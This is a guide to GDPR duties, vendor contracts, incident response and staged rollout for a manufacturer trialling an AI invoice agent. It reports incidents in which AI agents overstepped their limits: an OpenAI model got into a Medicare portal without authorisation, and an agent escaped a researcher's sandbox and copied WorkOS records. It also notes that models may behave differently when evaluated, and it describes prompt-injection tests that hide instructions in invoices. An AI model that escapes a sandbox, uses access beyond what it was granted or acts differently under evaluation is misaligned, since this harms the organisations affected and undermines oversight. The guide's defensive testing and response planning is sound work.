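
The GDPR assigns most duties according to two roles, controller and processor. CNIL's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), a guide from the French regulator, says that the controller "determines the purposes and means of the processing". A processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. In the invoice trial, the manufacturer is the controller because it decides why and how to process the invoices. A model provider that only runs the model for the manufacturer is a processor.

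The agent is neither a controller nor a processor under the GDPR. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) attributes the processing to the organisation that deploys the agent, even when the agent chooses the steps, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

One agent may contact several outside services, so the manufacturer has to work out each service's role. The table adapts the AEPD's examples to the invoice trial.

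| What the agent does | The outside service's likely role |
|---|---|
| Looks up an exchange rate without identifying anyone | None under the GDPR |
| Sends a supplier's email to a model provider for analysis | Processor |
| Gets an employee's billing details from a car rental company | Separate controller |
| Runs entirely on a vendor's service, using the manufacturer's personal data | Processor, probably with processors of its own |

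Using an agent does not always require a new legal justification. AEPD gives the example of an in-house agent that replaces an administrator and arranges travel using the same data and services, so the processing stays the same. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) stresses that adding an agent will often be a real change, so the company must reassess whether it complies. The invoice trial is such a change if the emails go to a model provider that did not receive them before.

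#### What Article 28 requires

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a binding written contract, which can be electronic, between a controller and each of its processors. According to the law firm White & Case, the processor must promise, among other things, to act only on the controller's documented instructions, impose confidentiality on its staff, keep the data secure and follow the rules on appointing other processors. Article 29 also applies the rule on instructions to anyone with access to the data who works under the controller or processor, unless EU or national law requires otherwise.

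"Handle our invoices" is a poor instruction because the agent decides for itself what to open. A better version would allow the vendor to process one invoice, its order and the matching contract to prepare a payment. The ICO warns against setting purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do, and says organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". The manufacturer cannot justify opening the whole mailbox to the agent by arguing that an old thread might someday explain a price.

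The rules on sub-processors matter because many vendors build their agents on another company's model. The vendor needs the manufacturer's written permission before it brings in the model provider as a sub-processor. This permission may be specific or general. If it is general, the vendor must announce any change of sub-processor so that the manufacturer can object. The vendor must also pass on the same data protection duties to the sub-processor, and it remains liable to the manufacturer if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

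If a processor breaks these rules by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself, Article 28(10) of the GDPR treats it as a controller for that processing. For example, if the agent's vendor uses the manufacturer's emails without permission to train a product for other customers, the vendor has a controller's full duties for that training. AEPD lists retraining among the purposes unrelated to the original controller. It accepts that such uses could be lawful, but expects the controller to keep them under control.

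#### When a supplier tries an agent on its client's data

The harder case is a company that handles data for clients and wants to test whether an agent would save it money. Suppose an outside bureau runs the manufacturer's payroll as a processor, under a contract that allows it to calculate and pay wages. It now wants to try an agent on the manufacturer's payslips.

The bureau can argue for going ahead because the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) let a processor decide some practical means, such as which software it uses. The bureau has always been free to replace its payroll program, and it would still be doing what the manufacturer asked if the agent calculated this month's wages.

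This argument covers only part of the trial. If an outside provider runs the model, it becomes a sub-processor, and the bureau needs the manufacturer's authorisation. The argument also fails if the bureau runs last year's payslips through the agent to see whether it gets the same results. Those wages are already paid, so the test doesn't serve the manufacturer. It serves the bureau's own purpose of deciding whether to buy the software, so Article 28(10) probably makes the bureau a controller for that test. The bureau would then need its own legal basis and have to inform the employees concerned. The manufacturer could also accuse it of breaking the contract.

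A trial on live work can serve both the manufacturer and the bureau. The bureau may calculate the manufacturer's wages as instructed, but also keep the agent's mistakes as examples for its own use with other clients. It needs the manufacturer's instruction for that second purpose too. The prospect of a better service may persuade the manufacturer to agree, but it can't replace that instruction.

Removing the employees' names doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bureau would have to process the original payslips to do it, and colleagues might still recognise the only person on a certain salary. The bureau could instead invent payslips, or try the agent on its own payroll after meeting its duties to its own staff. If it needs a client's data, it should ask the client for a written instruction that names the data, the model provider, the purpose and the end date. The client should be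 free to refuse without losing its normal service.

#### When an impact assessment is necessary

Article 35 requires the controller to assess the impact of any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms before starting it. The assessment describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the controller must consult the regulator before starting.

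AEPD calls agents a new technology but says that whether this duty applies depends on the processing and the type of agent. It also says a company should review any existing assessment of the work the agent will join. An agent that reads only invoices, mostly with business contact details, may well fall below the threshold. An agent that searches the whole mailbox, including a colleague's note about sick leave, comes much closer to it, and a payroll agent comes closer still.

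If the manufacturer decides against a full assessment, it should still write down its reasons and revisit them whenever the agent gains access to another source. Keeping this record is good practice and would help it answer a regulator's questions.

#### Where other jurisdictions differ

The UK keeps most of these rules in its own version of the GDPR. Under *Chapter IV Controller and processor*, a processor that sets its own purposes still counts as a controller, but the Information Commissioner adopts the standard contract clauses. The UK has also relaxed some limits on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* says the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) planned to consult on new guidance on such decisions in 2026. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* points out that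 the ICO's January 2026 report on agents sets out early views and is not formal guidance.

Deadlines can vary widely. In India, organisations must report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. CERT-In also advises them to keep logs for at least 180 days, longer than the 30 days suggested earlier for the full text in the invoice trial. A manufacturer with an Indian supplier or subsidiary should check which rules apply before setting a deletion date.

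### Keeping competing suppliers' prices apart

A contract may allow the agent to use a supplier's prices to check that supplier's invoices but not a competitor's. Suppose the packaging supplier charges the manufacturer €1.15 per carton and a rival charges €1.08. The agent checks the rival's invoice and saves a note that cartons cost €1.08 from July. Later it reads the packaging supplier's invoice, finds €1.15 too high and tells the clerk that the usual price is €1.08. She copies this sentence into her reply to the packaging supplier, so the rival's price reaches its competitor even though the agent sent no email.

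#### Separate memory

AEPD describes two extremes for an agent's memory. The company can put everything into a single store and let the agent decide what to use, or it can divide the memory by kind of work, by case and by user. A single store would be a poor choice for the invoice trial, because the agent would decide which supplier's notes were relevant.

The simplest solution is to delete the agent's notes after each invoice. If the manufacturer wants the agent to learn, the manufacturer can keep general lessons, such as the decimal format on German invoices, in a shared memory and require a person to approve each one. Facts about a supplier, including its prices, go into a separate memory that the software opens only for that supplier's invoices. The agent can then no longer notice when one supplier charges far more than another. The purchasing department can make that comparison separately,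 if the contracts allow it, and keep the result away from the invoice agent.

#### Separate indexes

Companies often give an agent a search index instead of a folder. The software splits the documents into short passages and returns those closest in meaning to each question. If both suppliers' contracts are in one index, a search for "carton price from July" may return the rival's clause first, because it matches the question just as well.

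The manufacturer can build a separate index for each supplier or label every passage with a supplier number. With labels, the company's software must filter the passages by supplier before the search, using the supplier it identified at the start of the task. If the agent is responsible for the filter, it can omit it. Removing a rival's passages after the model has read them is too late. Separate indexes take more work to maintain, but with them one wrong label cannot expose a passage to every search.

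#### Separate credentials

The credential for the packaging supplier's task should give access only to that supplier's contract, and credentials that partners supply should be limited in the same way. AEPD warns that a credential a user provides for one purpose should not be available to other tasks. If the rival gave the manufacturer a portal password, the agent must not have access to it while working on the packaging supplier's invoice.

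The separation also has to cover temporary copies, the test invoices and any notes that the vendor's service keeps. To check it, the manufacturer can put an unusual invented price, such as €1.0837, into a test copy of the rival's contract, run some of the packaging supplier's invoices, and search all the drafts, notes and logs from those runs for that number. Finding it would reveal a leak, but a search that finds nothing would not rule one out.

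### The trial agreement with the agent's vendor

The manufacturer can keep its promises to partners only if its vendor accepts matching limits. An article on Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, recommends a trial agreement that defines the agent's job much as an employer would define an employee's. For the invoice trial, the agreement could fix these points:

- **Data and access:** The agent may use the invoice mailbox, open orders and current contracts through its own credentials. The agreement names every outside system and the staff who may use the agent.
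- **Authority:** The agent drafts payments. It may pay up to €500 unaided only after the manufacturer approves the last stage in writing.
- **Evidence:** The logs show attempted and completed actions, inputs, approvals, errors, retries and results. The manufacturer can obtain them without the vendor's help.
- **Changes:** The vendor may not extend the agent's tasks, access, connections or autonomy without written approval.
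- **Pausing and ending:** Access to another supplier's contract pauses the trial, whereas a misread date leads to a correction and another test. The trial ends on a fixed date, and a wider rollout requires a new decision.

The article also recommends that the vendor and the manufacturer agree in advance on who evaluates the agent's performance, what human work they compare it with, and how they count failed or excluded transactions. Otherwise, the vendor could leave abandoned invoices out of its success rate.

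If the vendor handles personal data, the agreement also needs the Article 28 terms. Partners' confidentiality clauses may require more. If the packaging supplier requires the manufacturer to destroy the supplier's prices after use, the vendor must agree to delete them from its backups and test sets as well. The manufacturer should also forbid the vendor from using real invoices in demonstrations. It should require the vendor to report a suspected leak quickly enough for the manufacturer to meet its own deadlines, which the next section covers.

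Mondaq's article notes that contract terms generally determine who bears the consequences of a failure but don't prevent it, and that a vendor is unlikely to accept every risk. If the rival's price reaches the packaging supplier, compensation from the vendor may cover part of the manufacturer's loss, but it cannot make the price secret again. The article therefore recommends that the agreement give the customer evidence of how the agent behaves under pressure, including during attempted attacks. If a vendor refuses to allow tests of this behavior, the manufacturer should not give the agent confidential contracts.

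### What to tell partners and what to ask them

The manufacturer can now decide whom it must inform, whose permission it needs and whom it would be wise to tell anyway.

| Step | Kind of duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people which new recipients get their personal data and how long they keep it | Legal | Existing privacy information does not cover the model provider |
| Get a client's authorisation for a sub-processor | Legal, and often contractual too | The company handles personal data for that client |
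| Ask a supplier to approve a new use or recipient | Contractual | Its confidentiality clause does not already allow it |
| Ask a platform's owner to allow automated access | Contractual | Its terms forbid such access |
| Tell other suppliers about the trial | Good practice | No law or contract requires it |

The first duty is to the individuals, so an agreement with their employer does not fulfil it. The AEPD says that if an agent sends personal data to another company's AI service, both the users and the people the data concerns need to know. The manufacturer could update the privacy notice for its suppliers' staff and give its own employees a separate one. The ICO says a company that obtains personal data from someone other than the people concerned must inform them within a reasonable period.

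A request for approval should be specific enough for the supplier to judge the risk. For example, the manufacturer could write that, from 1 March to 31 May, an AI agent will read the supplier's invoices and current contract to draft payments, which a clerk will check. The request should name the model provider, state where and for how long the provider keeps the text, and confirm that nobody will use it for training. It should also explain how the manufacturer keeps competing suppliers' prices separate and name a person the supplier can call. If the contract requires written consent, the manufacturer has to wait for it and cannot treat silence as approval.

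If the manufacturer tells suppliers about the trial when no duty requires it, some will ask questions, and a few may object to a use that their contracts already permit. A public description of the agent's checks could also help a fraudster, so the letter should leave out details such as the payment limit. But a supplier that learns of the trial only after a leak will probably trust the manufacturer less, even if the contract allowed the trial. Suppliers who hear early may also point out a problem the manufacturer has missed, such as a portal password in an old attachment.

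If a supplier's contract lets it refuse permission and it does, the manufacturer's software should send that supplier's invoices straight to the clerk, before any model reads the email. An approval covers only what the supplier agreed to, so if the manufacturer later changes the model provider or wants to use the contract for another task, it has to check the clause again and, if necessary, ask again.

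## Stopping the agent and telling those affected

Suppose the clerk sees on the bank statement that the invoice agent has been paying the same supplier repeatedly since eight o'clock. She has to stop the agent at once, but that may not stop the payments. The manufacturer may also have to report the incident to a supplier or a regulator before it has worked out what happened.

### Stopping, revoking and cancelling

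OpenAI points out that ending an agent's task may leave another service still holding a valid token, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Responders also have to check any work the agent has handed to other systems.

In a looser set-up than the one described earlier, the agent writes payment orders into a queue, and a scheduling program pays them using a token that the agent obtained for it. If the clerk only stops the agent, the scheduler keeps paying the orders already in the queue. If the administrator only revokes the token, the bank still carries out the orders it has already accepted for tomorrow. If someone only empties the queue and calls the bank, the agent can refill the queue a minute later. The manufacturer must do all three and also tell the credential service to issue no new tokens.

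The mechanism for stopping an agent has to work on the machine, outside the model, because the model receives an order to stop only as more text. Summer Yue's orders to OpenClaw, for example, reached it this way.

The company cannot revoke some credentials itself. Mintlify (2026), which makes documentation software, described on its status page how it responded to a security incident at Composio, the supplier that connects its Slack agent to other services. It disabled the affected features, revoked its own credentials with Composio, and emailed the customers who might be affected. It said only that it had attempted to revoke its customers' credentials. In the invoice trial, a supplier's portal password would raise the same problem, because only the supplier can cancel it.

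### Who may order each step

OpenAI's response plan has four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. The version below adds a step for evidence and gives the decision to resume its own step.

| Step | In the invoice trial | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Freeze every running copy of the agent and accept no new tasks | Any clerk or administrator, without asking; the monitor, under rules agreed beforehand |
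| Contain | Revoke credentials, empty the payment queue, ask the bank to hold pending payments | The administrator on duty; the finance manager for the bank |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the machine's disk and memory, suspend the deletion of logs | The head of security |
| Repair | Recover money, correct records, replace exposed passwords, rebuild the machine | The finance manager for money and records; the administrator for systems |
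| Resume or end the trial | Confirm the cause, test the repair, write down the decision | The manager who owns the trial, with the head of security's agreement |

The clerk should not need permission to stop the agent. If she stops it over a false alarm, she has to process invoices by hand for a morning, but a delay can cost the manufacturer thousands of euros. In a small trial, it is safer to stop everything first and decide afterwards what was harmless. OpenAI recommends revoking only the narrowest affected authority so that useful work can continue, which makes sense for a company with dozens of agents.

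OpenAI would restrict automated responses to containment steps that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. For instance, the payment system could suspend the agent's credential after a third payment to one supplier in an hour, but it should not reclaim the money by itself, since the payments may be genuine.

Stopping the agent comes before collecting evidence because money may still be going out, but a careless stop can destroy the evidence. A short-lived container and its files disappear when its task ends, so the stop command should freeze the container instead of deleting it. Microsoft advises rebuilding the machine after suspicious behaviour, but someone must copy it first.

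OpenAI's premature restart of its ExploitGym test showed that the decision to resume deserves as much care as the decision to stop. Before the trial, the manufacturer should write down its conditions for restarting. A reasonable minimum is that it has found the cause and that the same input no longer has the same effect.

### How much money can leave

Suppose the looser set-up allows payments of up to €500, makes 20 an hour and has no daily cap. The clerk takes two hours to notice that something is wrong. She stops the agent, but the scheduler's token works for another hour. In the worst case, where every payment reaches the limit, the loss is

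limit × payments per hour × (hours to notice + hours until the token expires)

= €500 × 20 × (2 + 1) = €30,000, or 60 payments.

The table changes the set-up in one respect at a time.

| Change | Payments | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | €30,000 |
| Revoke the token as soon as the clerk notices | 40 | €20,000 |
| Notice after one hour | 40 | €20,000 |
| Allow at most 12 payments an hour | 36 | €18,000 |
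| Halve the limit to €250 | 60 | €15,000 |
| Notice after 15 minutes | 25 | €12,500 |
| Cap the total at €2,000 a day | 4 | €2,000 |

The daily cap reduces the loss most, by €28,000. It works even if nobody is watching, although it resets at midnight, so an incident that ran overnight could cost €4,000. It also reveals the problem sooner, because at 20 payments an hour the agent reaches the cap within about ten minutes, and a person then has to look. Without the cap, the manufacturer could still lose €2,500 even if it noticed within 15 minutes and revoked the token immediately.

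The cap also delays legitimate payments (see the section on approvals), and a clerk who has to extend it several times a day may start doing so without checking the payments. A separate cap for each supplier, perhaps €1,000 a day, would interrupt less legitimate work. It would catch repeated payments to one account but not a single wrong payment to each of 60 suppliers, so it should supplement the overall cap.

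Faster revocation is still worth having, because a cap on payments does nothing to limit how many contracts a stolen token can open.

### What the company can undo

If the 60 payments went to the real packaging supplier, the manufacturer will probably recover the money, if necessary by deducting it from later invoices. If they went to a fraudster, the bank can ask the receiving bank to return them, but the fraudster may have emptied the account by then. The manufacturer can restore a deleted record from a backup, but will lose any changes made since the last copy. It can correct a wrong price in the stock program, provided somebody also traces the orders that relied on it.

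The manufacturer can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked supplier price. Once a competitor has read that cartons cost €1.08, the manufacturer can at most get a promise to delete the email and not use the figure.

WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, received a promise of this kind in November 2026 from a security researcher who came forward after someone copied customer records from one of its internal tools. According to the researcher, an AI agent used in a cybersecurity test had escaped its sandbox and reached WorkOS unintentionally. WorkOS accepts this account in its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). WorkOS and an independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence with WorkOS's logs, so there is good reason to believe that the researcher's agent was responsible. But the only evidence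 in the bulletin that the data is gone and that nobody else received it is the researcher's word. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly explained how the agent got out.

### The Medicare portal and WorkOS

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching spending on medicines as part of its training and evaluation. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. OpenAI admitted the access and apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Medicare dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. The WorkOS dates come from the company's own bulletins.

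| | Medicare portal | WorkOS |
|---|---|---|
| First known access | 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the US) | 25 October |
| Discovery | By 12 August, by OpenAI | 30 October, by WorkOS |
| First notice | 10 September, from OpenAI to Services Australia | 2 November, from WorkOS to its customers |
| Access to discovery | Up to 54 days | 5 days |
| Discovery to notice | At least 29 days | 3 days |

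WorkOS gave notice much faster than OpenAI, but the two companies were in different positions. OpenAI ran the agent and had to tell the organisation whose system it had entered, while WorkOS was the organisation entered and told its own customers. The researcher's position was closer to OpenAI's, and the researcher contacted WorkOS between 3 and 5 November, only after WorkOS had published its first notice. A company trying an agent could be in either position.

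Both incidents were discovered partly by luck. OpenAI found the Medicare access because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review old test runs. At WorkOS, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system after the agent had finished copying records in bulk. The bulk copying came five days after the first access, so an alert on 25 October might have prevented most of the loss. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI emailed it. The prime minister wanted the investigation to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

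The 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. Sharing unfinished findings can cause needless alarm, and OpenAI was searching through billions of runs. But Services Australia could not fix its portal or examine its own logs while it waited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates.

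There was further delay after OpenAI sent its email. It went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security team did not open it until almost 36 hours later, in a daily check on a Friday afternoon. The team began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

Long delays before disclosure seem to be common. *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (Monsanto, 2026) describes the security firm Manifold Security's list of 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. The list leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed, so the usual delay may be longer.

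### When unauthorised reading is a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. If the invoice agent gets around a restriction and opens the payslips, that is therefore very probably a breach, even if the agent changes nothing and no person sees its output. The payslips may also have gone to the model provider and into the logs.

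If an administrator connected the whole mailbox by mistake and the agent read a colleague's note about sick leave, it is less clear whether this was a personal data breach, because the agent used the access it had. One could call it a breach of security, because nobody meant to grant that access, or a failure to limit the processing to what was necessary, which the GDPR also forbids. The GDPR requires controllers to document every personal data breach, including those they need not report, so the manufacturer should record the incident as a suspected breach and have its data protection adviser decide whether it was one.

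Unauthorised access can be serious even if it involves no personal data. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics from the Medicare portal, but no individual patient records. If the GDPR had applied, this might not have counted as a personal data breach. Services Australia still needed to know quickly so that it could replace the credentials and look for files the model had written.

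Sometimes the operator cannot tell whether its agent's access to data was authorised. OpenAI's agents also obtained survey statistics from a reporting system of the Victorian health department. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the Victorian agency's policies. In such a case, the operator should ask the data's owner instead of assuming the access was authorised.

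### Whom to notify and by when

Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR set the legal duties. The two deadlines marked as invented belong to the example.

| Who tells whom | When the duty applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's vendor, as processor, tells the manufacturer | Any personal data breach | Without undue delay; 12 hours in the trial agreement (invented) |
| Manufacturer, as controller, tells the regulator | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
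| Manufacturer tells the people concerned | The breach is likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| Manufacturer tells the packaging supplier | A suspected disclosure of its prices | 24 hours (invented) |

The processor must tell the controller about every breach, however minor, because the exception for low risk applies only to the controller's report to the regulator. The duty to tell the people affected has its own exceptions, for example if strong encryption made the data unreadable or later measures removed the high risk.

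The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which the EDPB takes to mean when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The EDPB accepts a short investigation to establish this, but not a delay until the account is complete. Article 33 lets the controller supply the information in phases, and a controller that reports after 72 hours has to give reasons.

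Contracts can set shorter notification deadlines than the law. Suppose the vendor discovers a leak at 9 a.m. on Monday and takes the full 12 hours it is allowed to tell the manufacturer. If the manufacturer's 24 hours to notify the packaging supplier start when the manufacturer itself learns of the leak, it has until 9 p.m. on Tuesday. If they start when a subcontractor such as the vendor learns of it, the manufacturer has only until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, which leaves 12 hours, mostly overnight. The manufacturer should check what starts the clock under each clause before it agrees to the vendor's deadline. CERT-In's six-hour rule, where it applies, leaves even less time.

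Laws may soon require more of AI developers. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that Australia's review of the Medicare incident is examining whether AI companies should have to notify and report. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

### What a first notice should contain

WorkOS's notice of 2 November, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), is a useful model because the company wrote it while knowing so little. It gives the day WorkOS found the access, the kinds of data involved and the steps taken so far. WorkOS also warns customers that fraudsters could use details from old conversations to make a false request look genuine, and promises to contact affected customers directly. The notice does not give the date the access began or the number of customers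 affected.

An early notice can prove incomplete or misleading. WorkOS's later bulletin added that some support messages contained the email addresses of customers' own users. Its first notice discussed the rise of attacks by AI agents, which could easily have led a customer to conclude that criminals had the data. Four days later, WorkOS said that nobody had acted with malicious intent. A first notice should describe what happened and not say who was responsible or why until there is evidence.

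Later findings can also contradict early reassurance. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. "We found no evidence" can mean that someone searched thoroughly or that nobody has looked yet, so the notice should make clear which.

Suppose the invoice agent's note has led the clerk to reveal the rival supplier's carton price, as in the earlier example. The manufacturer might write to the rival:

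> At 10:40 today we found that one of our staff had sent your carton price to another supplier. The figure came from a note by an AI agent that we are testing on invoices. We stopped the agent at 10:52 and have asked the recipient to delete the email. We have found no other disclosure in this week's messages, but we have not yet searched older ones. Please call Ms Keller on the number below with any questions. We will write again by 17:00 tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

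If the incident involves personal data, the report to the regulator must include the information listed in Article 33, which is the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records affected, a contact point, the likely consequences, and the measures taken or proposed. If the manufacturer doesn't know a number, it can give a range and correct it later.

The notice also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Before the trial, the manufacturer should collect a named contact and a telephone number from each partner. It should call that contact before it sends the written notice, because an email about a "security vulnerability" in a public inbox looks like any other tip-off.

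### A drill for the invoice trial

OpenAI recommends running response drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one with a compromised capability and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The manufacturer can combine the two in one morning, before the agent makes any payment unaided. The drill uses a test copy of the system with the looser payment queue, along with an invented supplier and contract and a bank account the manufacturer owns. Staff know that a drill will take place that week, but only its leader knows the day and the scenario.

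1. The leader replaces the PDF reader with a harmless test version that makes the agent pay the invented supplier €1 every three minutes. The agent also places three payments in the queue for the next day and sends an invented contract price to a test mailbox.
2. The leader notes when somebody first notices and when the agent actually stops.
3. The administrator revokes the credentials and cancels the pending payments. The leader then tries the old token, requests a new one and looks for the next day's payments. Both requests should fail, and the queue should be empty.
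4. The security staff copy the machine before anyone rebuilds it. Using the logs alone, they have one hour to establish what the agent paid and who received the price.
5. A manager who has heard only what the staff know at that point writes the first notice, and calls the contact at a partner that has agreed to take part.
6. The owner of the trial decides whether to resume and writes down what has to change first.

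The leader should repeat the drill late on a Friday with the administrator away, because many plans depend on one person who knows where the switch is.

The measured times can then replace the guesses in the earlier calculation. Suppose the staff took 35 minutes to notice the payments and another 10 to make the token useless. Without a daily cap, the real system could make 15 payments totalling €7,500 in those 45 minutes. If the manufacturer is unwilling to lose that much, it should lower the cap or speed up the slowest step, and run the drill again.

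## Starting small, testing the safeguards and widening the trial

A response drill shows how quickly staff can stop the agent. The manufacturer also has to decide how much the agent may do at first and what evidence would justify letting it do more. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an agent's access and autonomy are expanded step by step and reduced after failures.

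### Five stages for the invoice agent

One manager owns the whole trial and signs off on each move to a new stage, with the head of security's agreement. Each stage also has its own owner, who runs it day to day and can pause it. All the conditions in this table are invented.

| Stage and owner | Permitted data and powers | Conditions for starting | What pauses or ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data (administrator) | Invented emails, orders and contracts; no real accounts | The isolation checks pass; the trial has an end date | Pause if the agent reaches anything outside its sandbox |
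| Reading real data (purchasing manager) | New invoices, orders and contracts from ten suppliers that have agreed; read-only | The safeguard tests pass; the model provider's terms fit the suppliers' contracts | Pause if it opens another supplier's contract; end if a price leaves the company |
| Drafts (finance manager) | The same records for every supplier whose contract allows it; one draft per invoice | 300 invoices read with no unauthorised action | Pause if the same serious error appears twice; end if a price leaves the company |
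| Approved payments (finance manager) | The same records; a program pays once the clerk approves | The clerk refuses most of the invented bad requests; the approval and stop tests pass again | Pause if a payment differs from what she approved; end if the cause stays unknown after two weeks |
| Small payments unaided (finance manager) | Up to €500 to the account on record, €2,000 a day in total | 3,000 clean runs on this exact system; a successful response drill | Pause after any payment without a matching order; end if it happens again after a repair |

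While the agent only reads real data, the clerk does all the work as usual. The agent writes its answers to a file that nobody acts on, and the clerk later compares them with her own. A wrong answer therefore does no harm, although a leaked price still would. The ten suppliers have to agree to this comparison because their contracts may let the company use their prices only for ordering and paying.

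With drafts, the clerk opens the payment system and releases each payment herself. With approved payments, a program pays as soon as she clicks to approve, so the approval mechanism has to work. This stage should already use the redesigned process, in which one model fills in a form and ordinary software makes the payment. Otherwise, the manufacturer would collect evidence about the less restricted drafting agent and then let a different system pay on its own.

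The last stage also needs new permission from some suppliers. The manufacturer's letter described a trial from 1 March to 31 May in which a clerk checks every draft, so suppliers that agreed to it have not agreed to payments without a clerk's check. Since 3,000 runs take about 30 working days, the three months are probably just enough for the stages up to approved payments. Payments without a clerk's check would then need a second trial with its own dates.

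OpenAI recommends writing down, before each expansion of an agent's role, how the agent could fail or be abused in that role, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. If a fault pauses the trial, it should resume at a stage where the same fault could do no damage. For example, an agent that paid the wrong supplier would go back to drafting payments.

### How narrow should a trial be?

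The cyber agencies want companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The best argument for this limit is that nobody can yet verify an agent's behaviour well enough to rely on it. The agencies warn that existing security evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording and reflect only part of real working conditions. Models may also behave differently during evaluation. If a company cannot predict what an agent will do, the most dependable way to limit harm is to restrict what the agent can access. By that argument, the agent in the trial should not have access to suppliers' prices.

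The opposing argument is that a tightly closed trial shows little about real work. TechRadar's *From Black Box to White Box*, an opinion piece by the chief information officer of the IT services company Globant, argues that isolation gives an illusion of safety and removes the context an agent needs to be useful. It says isolated agents rarely become more than expensive prototypes, and recommends "progressive exposure", or widening access as the agent proves reliable. The article also claims that nearly 95% of AI pilots stall before production because companies lose confidence in them, but it gives no source for the figure or the cause. Globant benefits when companies adopt more AI.

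Cases described earlier provide better evidence for this side. Summer Yue's assistant handled a toy inbox but not her much larger real one. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in limited internal use in ways its earlier tests had not revealed. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, also accepts that a sandbox cannot fully reproduce the complexity of live operation.

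Strict limits may also drive staff to tools the company has not approved. OpenAI warns that this can happen when controls make legitimate work difficult, though it too sells agents. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 respondents for the software vendor AvePoint, found that 17.6% of organisations did not know whether employees were using unsanctioned generative AI tools, up from 6.3% in 2025. This loss of oversight is worrying, but the figures don't show that strict trials caused it, and staff may turn to such tools just as readily at companies that offer no trial.

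Both sides want access to grow gradually, but they differ mainly on whether a trial should ever include sensitive data. A company can often make a trial realistic without it. Yue's workflow broke because the inbox was so large, and the manufacturer could test for that with 5,000 invented emails, including long threads, poor scans and contradictory price lists.

Invented data will miss some oddities of real suppliers, so letting the agent read a limited set of real records is a reasonable next step. This goes beyond the agencies' advice, so the manufacturer should record it as a deliberate exception and give the reason. The manufacturer can leave out the contracts with the strictest confidentiality clauses.

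The manufacturer needs a quick way to handle exceptions so that staff don't work around the limits. OpenAI says that when a control blocks a task, operators should know which control it was and what evidence would justify an exception. If the clerk gets an answer within two days, she has less reason to paste a contract into a chatbot on her phone.

### Testing the safeguards as well as the agent

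If a tester hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent ignores it, the tester learns something about the model but not whether the payment system would have stopped a bad payment. Testing that safeguard requires making a forbidden payment request. The tester can do this with a short script that uses the agent's own credential, rather than waiting for the model to misbehave.

The following tests use a copy of the system, invented suppliers and a bank account the manufacturer owns.

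| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a pass | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | Hides a request for new bank details in an otherwise normal invoice | The bank details stay the same and no money goes elsewhere | The agent ignored the text, so nothing tested the safeguard |
| Wrong tool call | Sends a €5,000 payment, a duplicate and a payment to a new account from a script | The payment system refuses all three and logs them | The harness hides the payment tool from the model, but the credential still works |
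| Failed approval service | Switches the service off, delays its answer, then makes it return nonsense | Every payment waits and somebody receives an alert | The screen shows an error, but the payment goes out |
| Stop order | Gives the order halfway through a batch, with payments in the queue | No further payment leaves, and the old token fails | The control panel shows "stopped" while the queue keeps running |

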